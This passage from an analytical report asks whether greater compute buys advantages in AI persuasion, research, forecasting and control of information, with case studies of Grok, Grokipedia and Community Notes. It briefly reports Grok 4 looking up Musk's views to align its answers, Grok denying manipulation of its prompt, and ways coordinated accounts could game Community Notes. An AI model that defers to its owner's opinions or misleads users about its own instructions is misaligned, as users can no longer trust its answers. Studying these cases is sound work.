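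Access to people's phones and feeds is a separate barrier. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that verification systems control entry to many digital platforms and may become stricter as AI improves. Someone with abundant compute can generate a million messages but can't deliver them through accounts that a platform has closed. California and North Dakota also limit how campaigns use the access they have, by requiring them to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

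It is less clear how much disclosure reduces persuasion. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. But participants were paid to stay in the conversation. An AI label could still make voters less likely to answer a text, and a survey experiment wouldn't detect that.

Conversations can also help train more persuasive models. Javaid reports that campaign bots record what each voter wants, and that campaigns use this to shape later messages. A campaign that could measure which conversations persuaded voters could train a reward model like the one that improved the small Llama. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the debater experiments, does not let the researchers share most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with their results could help others train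 persuasive models. An actor with a large audience may therefore be able to use its many conversations to improve post-training, which would make each later conversation more persuasive.

Many people already ask general-purpose assistants political questions without prompting from a campaign. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 such questions a week, from research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. If that is even roughly right, the assistants get far more political questions in a week than the Wisconsin campaign got replies. Whoever decides how those assistants answer doesn't have to recruit anyone. But that advantage comes from controlling the tool, and it would remain if every user had the same amount of compute.

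### How long the effect lasts

A campaign that reaches someone once may lose most of its effect over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants in their experiments on political attitudes, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining advantage was 1.5 points.

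Much of the loss probably comes early. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effects in the table faded as much as those in the debater experiments, the campaign with 100,000 conversations would have moved the city by one point at first and by about 0.15 points ten months later.

To make a change in opinion last, a campaign would have to talk to the same people again. The number of conversations then matters even more, since a lasting effect on a million people might take several million of them. It isn't known whether repeat conversations add to the effect of the first, only restore what has faded, or do neither. The table assumes that extra conversations reach new people, and using them on the same people instead could have a larger or smaller effect.

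The fading of persuasive effects matters less when people have to act only once. An actor with a limited budget can wait to spend it until the last days before an election, because a vote cast while the effect is strong still counts after the effect fades. Waiting also leaves an opponent little time to correct anything.

Getting people to act seems to depend even less on having the best model. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. In the second of two experiments, conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, and results were broadly consistent across the models. The eight strategies tested had effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Giving people facts about the issue was among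 the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting them to sign.

The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot may so be most useful for turning out a side's own supporters, who are also the most likely to reply to it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way is getting people to engage, rather than finding the right technique. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were in a paid survey. In the debater study's separate donation test, AI raised far more for charity than professional fundraisers did, yet about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

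### Which advantage in compute matters

Model scale therefore adds little persuasive power beyond an affordable level. A ministry that trains or rents a model ten times larger than the newspaper's can expect a lead of perhaps a point or two per conversation, and the newspaper could close that gap with a better post-trained model. The evidence is weaker for models much more capable than those tested, since nobody has measured how persuasive they are.

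The ability to hold many more conversations is the advantage that could decide a contest. At present, a ministry would get it mainly by paying for advertising, contact lists and staff, so giving the newspaper computing time would do little to close the gap. If people became willing to talk to political chatbots without much encouragement, computing would make up most of the cost of each conversation, and a side with ten times the compute could reach close to ten times as many people.

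## Does more compute buy better research and forecasts?

A large compute budget could matter more for research and forecasting than for persuasion, because persuasion needs an audience and most people ignore a political chatbot. A ministry can run an AI research assistant all weekend on the likely effects of a bill without anyone agreeing to talk to it. Whether the budget does matter more depends on how soon extra spending stops producing better answers and how long rivals wait for an equally good model.

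### When AI does the development work

The quality of the underlying models used to be the main limit on epistemic tools. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought argues that many useful tools could probably run on current models but still need development effort. Once AI systems can do the design, programming and experiments, an actor can use compute to supply that effort. A ministry that wanted its own forecasting tool could run copies of a model as designers, programmers and testers instead of spending two years recruiting a team.

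Forethought expects compute, trust and ways of measuring truth to become the scarce inputs. Trust is scarce partly because people may stay with whichever tool they relied on first. Measuring truth matters because automated development needs a score to optimize. Developers can score a forecast once the outcome is known. They could also train models only on text from before a certain date and test them on what happened next. But they have no such score for whether a summary of a bill clarifies it or merely satisfies readers. A tool trained to please readers could become very persuasive without becoming more accurate, and its developers might not notice.

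Human judges can score work where no other score exists, but their time becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of the work. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own. A newspaper's editors, for example, could do this without a large computing budget.

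Forethought also argues that building a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible actors tend to have more of. Automation shifts the bottleneck towards compute, which Forethought calls "more symmetrically available". This is compatible with expecting rich actors to build the best tools, because access to compute depends on wealth rather than honesty. A newspaper with forty years of experience in checking claims has an advantage over a propagandist today, but it would lose much of that advantage if the propagandist could rent enough compute to build an equally polished tool.

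### Cheaper compute spreads capabilities without closing the gap

Falling prices help the newspaper, but they help the ministry too. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a quantity they call compute investment efficiency, which is how much model performance a given amount of spending on training compute buys. It combines how many operations a dollar buys with how well the training algorithm uses them. If i is the investment, performance is

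p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

The access effect (a given level of performance costs less) and the performance effect (a given investment achieves more) describe the same improvement, and the performance effect helps small spenders as well as large ones.

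Suppose efficiency doubles every year and the ministry always spends 16 times as much on training as the newspaper. The newspaper can match the ministry's current model after four doublings, which take four years. By then the ministry's newest model has also gained a factor of 16, so the newspaper is still four years behind. If the ministry instead doubles its spending every two years while the newspaper's stays flat, the newspaper still matches today's model in four years, but needs six more to match the model the ministry has by then. Pilz and colleagues think large developers have widened their lead by increasing their spending and by keeping better algorithms to themselves.

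A performance ceiling can close the gap between people with more compute and people with less. Once a model reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, a better one is hardly more useful, and everyone else can catch up as compute gets cheaper. Finding every clause in a bill that affects the audit may have a similar ceiling, because the number of clauses is limited. But where people are paid for beating an opponent, as in trading or a lawsuit, a tiny lead can bring a large reward even when performance is close to the ceiling.

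### What a delay costs

Few newspapers will ever train a large model. They will rent one from a supplier or download one, so the gap they face is mostly a delay. If capability doubles every D months and a rival's model is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A delay of four months with a doubling time of four months puts the leader ahead by a factor of two.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it had estimated the delay at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer delays for some skills, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. It also reports that models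 small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

The best-known measure of the doubling time comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The last column below uses seven months, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, in case progress slows.

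| Delay | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models overall) | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months (cyber, visual reasoning) | 5 times | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 12 months (models on a consumer graphics card) | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

These factors are rough because the delay comes from an index of benchmark scores, on which a model can't be "twice as good", while the doubling time comes from the length of mostly technical tasks. Even on Epoch AI's index, similar gaps in points can correspond to different lengths of time. The four-month delay corresponded to 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

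The true delay may also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An eight-month delay with a four-month doubling time would put the leader ahead by a factor of four.

How much a factor of two matters depends on the job. Suppose the ministry's model can usually manage tasks that take a lawyer 16 hours, and the newspaper's can usually manage tasks that take 8. If tracing the hidden audit exemption takes a lawyer 6 hours, both models will probably find it. If it takes 12, the newspaper will probably miss it, unless an editor can split the work into shorter pieces.

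The newspaper can avoid the open-weight delay by subscribing to a closed model, but it still has to wait through the months when a company uses a new model only internally. If the delay and the doubling time stay the same, the leader stays ahead by a constant multiple.

### What extra spending bought on 68 open problems

Two actors with the same model can still have very different budgets for running it. One of the few public tests of how much a larger budget helps with hard research comes from mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them because solving any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

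Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models, which included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none on the same budget, so success depended on having the newest model.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and the number of solved conjectures rose from two to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. The three extra solutions therefore cost about $67,000 each on average, compared with about $10,000 each for the first two.

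A pricing mistake allows a slightly finer comparison. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued until they had cost between $545 and $572. Astra also solved a third conjecture during that run, for $405, but the official score doesn't count that solution. The 65 failed attempts and three successes together cost about $37,000.

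| What counts | Conjectures solved | Total cost | Cost of each further solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, up to $300 per attempt | 2 | about $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Main run, up to about $550 per attempt | 3 | about $37,000 | $17,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $90,000 |

The last row assumes that the $220,000 includes the main run.

This looks like steeply diminishing returns, but other factors may have affected the result. The extra attempts varied in budget and software, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Some of the money went to solving the same conjectures again, since Astra solved one in all six attempts and another in all four. During the main run, the tool that tracked Astra's remaining budget used the wrong prices, which may have changed how Astra paced its work. With only five solutions in total, one more or one fewer lucky attempt would noticeably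 change the result.

Most of the money went on failures. Each of the three extra conjectures was solved in an attempt that cost between $363 and $617, but Astra also completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none. If each attempt had a one in three chance, three attempts would solve a conjecture about 70% of the time, which means few of the 56 can have been that easy for Astra. A big budget mainly pays for searching in many places without knowing which will yield anything. A newspaper with a good tip about which clause to examine could get much of the same benefit for a few hundred dollars.

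If these numbers carried over to political research, the exponent m in Tullock's contest formula would be about 0.4 (2.5 is roughly 11 to the power 0.38), and a newspaper outspent ten to one would have about a 29% chance of winning. This is a guess from one field, but it puts research between the two ways of spending on persuasion, where m was about 0.06 for a larger model and 1 for more conversations. The test may also understate what Astra can do, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

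The scores were also soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI noted in September that companies had disclosed little about how much compute their most impressive results took. Outsiders can check the proofs in Lean, but they can't tell whether another group could have found them with a tenth of the compute.

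### AI forecasters

Forecasting is closer to what a government or opposition party would use than pure mathematics is, and AI has improved at it very quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

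Contests like this are weak evidence that AI is better than the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares them to exhibition matches, and its author has no obvious reason to play down the results of Preseen, an AI forecasting company he has worked with. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a more careful comparison published in December, reports that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

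In the Metaculus tournament, adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse, and all 274 bots combined lost to the professionals by 12 points. A ministry that averaged the answers of hundreds of mediocre bots might do worse than a newspaper with a few good ones. But the tournament didn't test the same bot with different budgets, so it can't show how much extra compute would help a good bot.

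Startups and hobbyists build the best AI forecasters by adapting models from the large companies. Hindustan Times describes systems in which models from several firms debate a question, and others that replay past events to see which instructions would have worked best. Mantic, a British startup, gives its system paywalled data. These methods need skill and data more than a giant data centre, but they rely on models that only companies with giant data centres could train.

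AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster than human ones. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the same blog, an AI took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, an opposition party with an ordinary subscription would soon have forecasts close to the best available. There is also a limit to how much compute can improve forecasts, because some events depend on chance.

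However, the strongest results are for questions such as whether a party will win an election. A government planning a power grab would want to know what difference it would make to lower the retirement age for judges. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like this and found it significantly worse at them. Experts there thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. Until that changes, neither the ministry nor the newspaper can rely on AI for the forecasts that would matter most in a struggle for power.

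If AI does improve at research and forecasting, the advantage may come from private information. A ministry that knows which judges plan to retire can give its forecaster facts that a newspaper can't get, and more compute wouldn't make up for the missing facts.

### Who profits from better forecasts

Financial and prediction markets are a test of whether having better information makes people richer. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so anyone whose estimate is more accurate than the current price can expect to profit.

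A few AI forecasters have made very large gains. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Yet Preseen wasn't in the top five of the Metaculus Cup, while FutureSearch, which came fifth, had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. So contest results were a poor guide to profits. The developer's gain is also a single case that became famous because it was extreme, while people who lost similar stakes went unreported.

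Profits are concentrated. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, another large prediction market, and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Ordinary users lost an estimated $583.5 million on Kalshi between its launch in 2021 and May 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*. A Bloomberg analysis, described in Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, found that most of Polymarket's profits went to a small group of high-volume traders who were probably using automated strategies.

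The winners did not necessarily have better forecasts, because stakes on Polymarket are as unequal as profits. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the top 1% of accounts accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. The two percentages cover different groups, since one counts only profitable users, but people who bet most of the money would collect most of the winnings even if they had no special skill. Akey and colleagues found that traders who had a good month were only modestly more likely to have another, and they warn that even this may reflect which traders stayed in the sample.

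Being early and trading carefully may matter more to a trader's profits than being right. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a paper by Joshua Della Vedova in which more accurate traders weren't more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had moved. Profits went to traders who got in early and waited for a good price. A trader who learns something a day late may therefore earn nothing from it, whereas a newspaper that learns of the audit exemption a day after the ministry's allies can still publish a useful story.

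Access to AI forecasts could make this inequality worse. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. He also predicts that AI will soon dominate prediction markets, leaving little profit for ordinary traders who can't afford expensive tools. He sells such tools, so he has a reason to make them sound indispensable.

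When a well-informed trader buys a contract, its price rises, which reveals some of the trader's information to everyone for free. This may be why limiting large traders can make prices less informative. In the last month before the 2024 election, PredictIt, which had an $850 limit, gave Donald Trump an average chance of 53%, while markets without such a limit gave him 57–60%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the lower figure as less accurate because Trump won. One election can't settle which estimate was better, but it is plausible that the limit made PredictIt less accurate. On Kalshi, heavy traders whose bets don't follow their politics do most of the trading, which keeps partisan bettors from setting the price.

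### Does an information lead compound?

Forethought worries that whoever has the best epistemic tools will turn better information into money or power, use that money or power to get still better tools, and stay ahead. Whether the lead grows depends on how much of the advantage is lost at each step.

Suppose one side has r times as much compute as the other. Results grow as compute to the power a, and rewards grow as results to the power b. If both sides spend their rewards on compute for the next round, the new ratio is

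r^(ab)

The lead grows only if a times b is greater than 1. The Erdős figures suggest that a is about 0.4. If rewards are proportional to results (b = 1), a tenfold lead in compute shrinks to 2.5 after one round and 1.4 after two. The lead would grow only if b exceeded 2.5, meaning that doubling the results would bring more than 5.7 times the reward. This simple model leaves out savings from earlier rounds, which would slow the shrinkage. Its value for a also comes from an untidy comparison in one field.

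In prediction markets, competition and the size of the market seem likely to keep b low over time. If Preseen's developer had kept up his rate of return for another seven months, he would have had about $107 billion, more than four times the total traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026. Other traders would have run out of money long before then, and his trades would have moved prices against him. Stock and bond markets are much larger, so a lead could last longer there, but the public evidence that AI forecasters beat them is mostly founders' claims. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked.

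Politics can have a much higher b. A party with slightly better forecasts might win 51% of the seats and control the whole government. It doesn't have to reveal what it knows by trading, and it can use public money to buy more compute. Its advantage would compound mostly through power, since rivals might have an equally good forecaster a few months later. By then the government could have appointed judges, who would stay in office however good the opposition's forecasts became.

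## Which advantages remain when everyone can use the same tool?

Even if the opposition gets a forecaster as good as the government's in time to use it, and can afford to run it, both sides still depend on the company that decides how the forecaster answers. The government may also have records, legal powers or channels to the public that don't come with a subscription.

### The supplier's advantage

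Hackenburg and colleagues, discussing their experiments with expert debaters, describe two ways persuasive AI could strengthen people who are already powerful. Rich actors might get the best systems first, which broad access would help prevent. But even if all users had equal access, suppliers could gain power because they decide which positions their models will and won't argue for.

For example, suppose two campaigns in a city of a million voters use the same chatbot. Each talks to 100,000 people and shifts them by 10 points, so the effects cancel out. If the supplier makes the chatbot half as persuasive for one side, the other side gains half a point across the city. To catch up, the weakened campaign would need twice as many conversations and would have to pay for advertising to find those people. The supplier only has to change an instruction. The chatbot doesn't have to refuse any requests,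 because it will probably persuade fewer people if it uses fewer facts when arguing for one side.

The same control makes safeguards possible. GPT-5.2 protected people from false claims by arguing against the conspiracy theories that researchers had told it to promote. A supplier could use the same method to make its model argue against true claims that would damage the supplier. Audiences are unlikely to correct for this, because people in the debater experiments were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion may depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems.

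Competition limits a supplier's power because a campaign that notices slanted answers can switch to another supplier, but a small slant is hard to notice. If a supplier distorts one answer in a hundred, someone who asks 20 questions has an 82% chance of seeing no distorted answers. They would have to ask about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and they would still have to recognise it.

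### Grok and central control

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Anyone on X can tag it in a public thread and ask whether a post is true. Its answers depend partly on a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so one change to the prompt can affect everyone who asks.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply to a request to confirm a baseball player's salary. When CNBC asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered that they hadn't, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Someone deleted many of the replies within hours, but xAI took more than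 a day to explain them. Its explanation, which Gizmodo quotes, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

This change was easy to spot because Grok's remarks had nothing to do with the questions. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, few users would have had reason to suspect anything, and asking Grok would not have helped them.

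xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without a review. It had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February too, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also told it to assume that some information from the media is biased (Fortune, 2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

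Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later blamed a software update on 7 July that accidentally restored discarded instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If that account is right, the prompt xAI had published did not include all the instructions Grok was following.

A supplier can influence a model's answers without giving it an instruction. In another statement that month, quoted in Willison (2025), xAI said that when a user asked its new Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this.

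The New York Times later measured how far Grok's politics had moved by asking it 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

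Some changes followed Musk's own complaints. For example, WUSF (2025), a public radio station, reports that when a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". The mixed results across 41 questions suggest that xAI could change a particular answer more reliably than move the whole model in one direction.

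### An encyclopedia with one author

xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. They used a program that estimates how likely it is that the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies seemed more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats' biographies.

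This mostly followed the politicians' own voting records, although it looks like favouritism towards Republicans. Biographies of the most conservative politicians moved right, and those of the most liberal moved left. Across 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, a biography's apparent leaning changed about twice as steeply with the politician's ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favoured candidates Musk had backed. On their measure, biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, while those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races moved right by 0.156. The difference could easily be chance, but the comparison could also have missed a small bias. The program also can't distinguish a biography that takes a politician's side from one that describes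 the politician's positions in more detail.

So there is no good evidence that Musk used Grokipedia to help his candidates. But the slant could have appeared in hundreds of articles without anyone intending it, because when one model writes every article, its tendencies recur throughout. Wikipedia's many editors can correct one another, and earlier research that Koch and Posztos cited found less bias in articles that editors had revised more often.

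### Community Notes and public rules

X also runs Community Notes, a system that gives its owner much less control over individual answers. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other support it.

The calculation places raters on a scale of viewpoints according to how they have rated notes in the past. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula it uses to predict a rating:

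μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and μ is their average across the system. The rater's generosity is i_u, the rater's viewpoint is f_u, and the note's slant is f_n. The helpfulness that remains after allowing for the other terms is i_n. The program searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, and X generally shows a note if i_n is above 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and nine in ten are on the left (−0.5), with the rest on the right (+0.5). The first note gets 0.9 from each side. The second gets 1.0 from the left and 0.2 from the right. A simple average would favour the second note, by 0.92 to 0.90. Leaving aside some technical adjustments, the formula gives the first note a helpfulness of 0.6 and no slant, and the second a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of −0.8, so X would show only the first.

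X publishes the code for Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings. For *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), researchers ran the main scoring step on the program's entire history in less than a day. A newspaper that suspected X of hiding a note could do the same, but it has no comparable way to check why Grok gave a particular answer.

#### Speed and reach

The need for agreement among raters keeps most notes from appearing. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million notes from the program's first four years. Only 8.3% achieved the "Helpful" status that makes a note public, which took an average of 26 hours. Almost 88% never got enough ratings, or enough agreement, for a verdict.

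Political notes have particular difficulty reaching users. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, which found that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later lost their status and disappeared, and that notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear than others.

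In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they appeared, but by only 11.6% when earlier reposts were also counted. A note about the ministry's audit exemption might therefore come too late to affect a vote the next day, and the ministry's supporters might never rate it helpful.

#### Manipulation

Public rules also help people who want to cheat. Using X's published data, Selvam and colleagues showed that coordinated accounts could create a false appearance of agreement between opposing sides. For up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes they examined, fewer than ten ratings from such accounts could have pushed the note above the threshold. This result covers only the core formula, without X's other protections, and the company has since added defences. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community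 Notes at xAI, which gave them both an interest in presenting the system as fixable and the ability to fix it.

Dishonest raters can also try to suppress helpful notes. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm could fail completely when 5–20% of raters did this, with the exact share depending on how polarised the other raters were.

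### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write Community Notes. Human volunteers still rate every note. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, counted 24 active AI accounts up to March 2026. These accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of the notes that X displayed. On political subjects, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones.

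Notes took about six hours to get a verdict, regardless of who wrote them. AI can write a note within minutes, but volunteers with different politics still take just as long to rate it.

The share of notes written by AI then rose quickly. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In 2024, according to Indicator, the most productive 7.5% of authors wrote half of visible notes. In its report on the AI accounts, Indicator warned that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

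X shows a different kind of concentration, because the company that runs the platform also wrote most of the public corrections (Community Notes) displayed there in June 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of them came from the Community Writer, the largest AI writer, which runs on Grok models and operates several accounts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who built the Community Writer, work for SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself.

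SpaceXAI has limited its own advantage in some ways. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers and must meet the same standards. AI writers whose notes often succeed may submit up to 500 a day, while less successful ones get much smaller quotas. SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code, and volunteers can reject anything it writes. Humans still cover subjects that AI misses. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI proposal.

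However, the company now has considerable influence over what the volunteers rate. A program that proposes 41% of all notes affects which claims people examine first and how they understand the dispute. SpaceXAI trains it partly on notes that raters have found helpful, so it learns to write notes that people on both sides will accept. Accurate notes are probably more likely to be accepted, but Miller and colleagues measure approval rather than accuracy. If volunteers began to ask Grok whether each note was right, the same company would be writing the notes and advising the people who judge them.

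### Advantages other than control of the model

#### Platforms and default settings

A platform's owner decides what users see when they aren't searching for it. Miller and colleagues mention that in 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. Fact-checkers could still investigate the same claims with the same AI tools, but Meta no longer put their findings next to the posts. Indicator reports that Meta and TikTok, which also copied the idea, don't publish data as X does. Outsiders therefore can't check the two companies' notes in the same way.

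Being the default tool on a platform has a similar effect. On X, a reader can ask Grok about a post without leaving the conversation, but has to open another app to ask a rival chatbot. X also counts questions such as "@grok is this true?" when it chooses which posts to send to AI note writers. A popular default therefore gives its owner both more users and more information about what people doubt.

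#### Private data and stored conversations

Two organisations with the same model may have very different information to give it. The ministry has its tax and court records, for example, and suppliers and platforms have the data they collect. SpaceXAI gave one of the Community Writer's models extra post-training on Community Notes data. Rivals can read much of the same material, because the notes and ratings are public, but X's terms forbid outsiders from using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes).

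Stored conversations give a supplier information that isn't public. If many reporters used the same assistant, its records could show which clauses of a bill they were investigating and which explanations satisfied them. Giving everyone the same model doesn't give them these records, which grow with each new user.

#### Legal power

A government can order a supplier to change what its tool tells people, or to hand over what people have told it. This power may serve the public, as in California's and North Dakota's disclosure rules for campaign chatbots. But a government could also use it to make a chatbot include a misleading sentence, or to forbid it from discussing an audit, unless a constitution and independent courts prevented this.

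A newspaper that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would be protected from an order to the model's supplier, but not from an order to the newspaper itself.

#### Secrecy

People can't prepare for a capability they don't know exists. If a ministry could predict how each judge would respond to a legal argument, the opposition might see only a run of well-chosen cases. Similarly, outsiders can't prepare for the capabilities of a model that a company is still using only internally.

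Suppliers can also keep quiet about how a public tool works. Grokipedia stopped reviewing users' suggested edits in about April 2026. An August article on the legal site Lawfare, which Koch and Posztos cite, said Grokipedia had told nobody. For months, people could have submitted corrections believing they were being reviewed.

### Trust lock-in

People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption makes a tool seem more trustworthy. A tool that doesn't deserve its position can therefore become so established that better ones can't displace it, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. Someone with an agenda might build such a tool deliberately. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive early, and that its owner's commercial interests will lead the tool to praise itself and disparage its rivals.

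The loop can hold back a better tool. Suppose, in a hypothetical market, that an established tool has 80% of users and a rival that is twice as accurate has 20%. People reconsidering their choice are influenced by accuracy, but also by friends, search results and the recommendations of the tool they already use. If a tool's appeal is its accuracy multiplied by the square of its share, the established tool scores 0.64 (1 × 0.8²) and the rival scores 0.08 (2 × 0.2²). The rival attracts only 11% of the people who are choosing, so its share falls. It would grow only if its share exceeded a third of all users.

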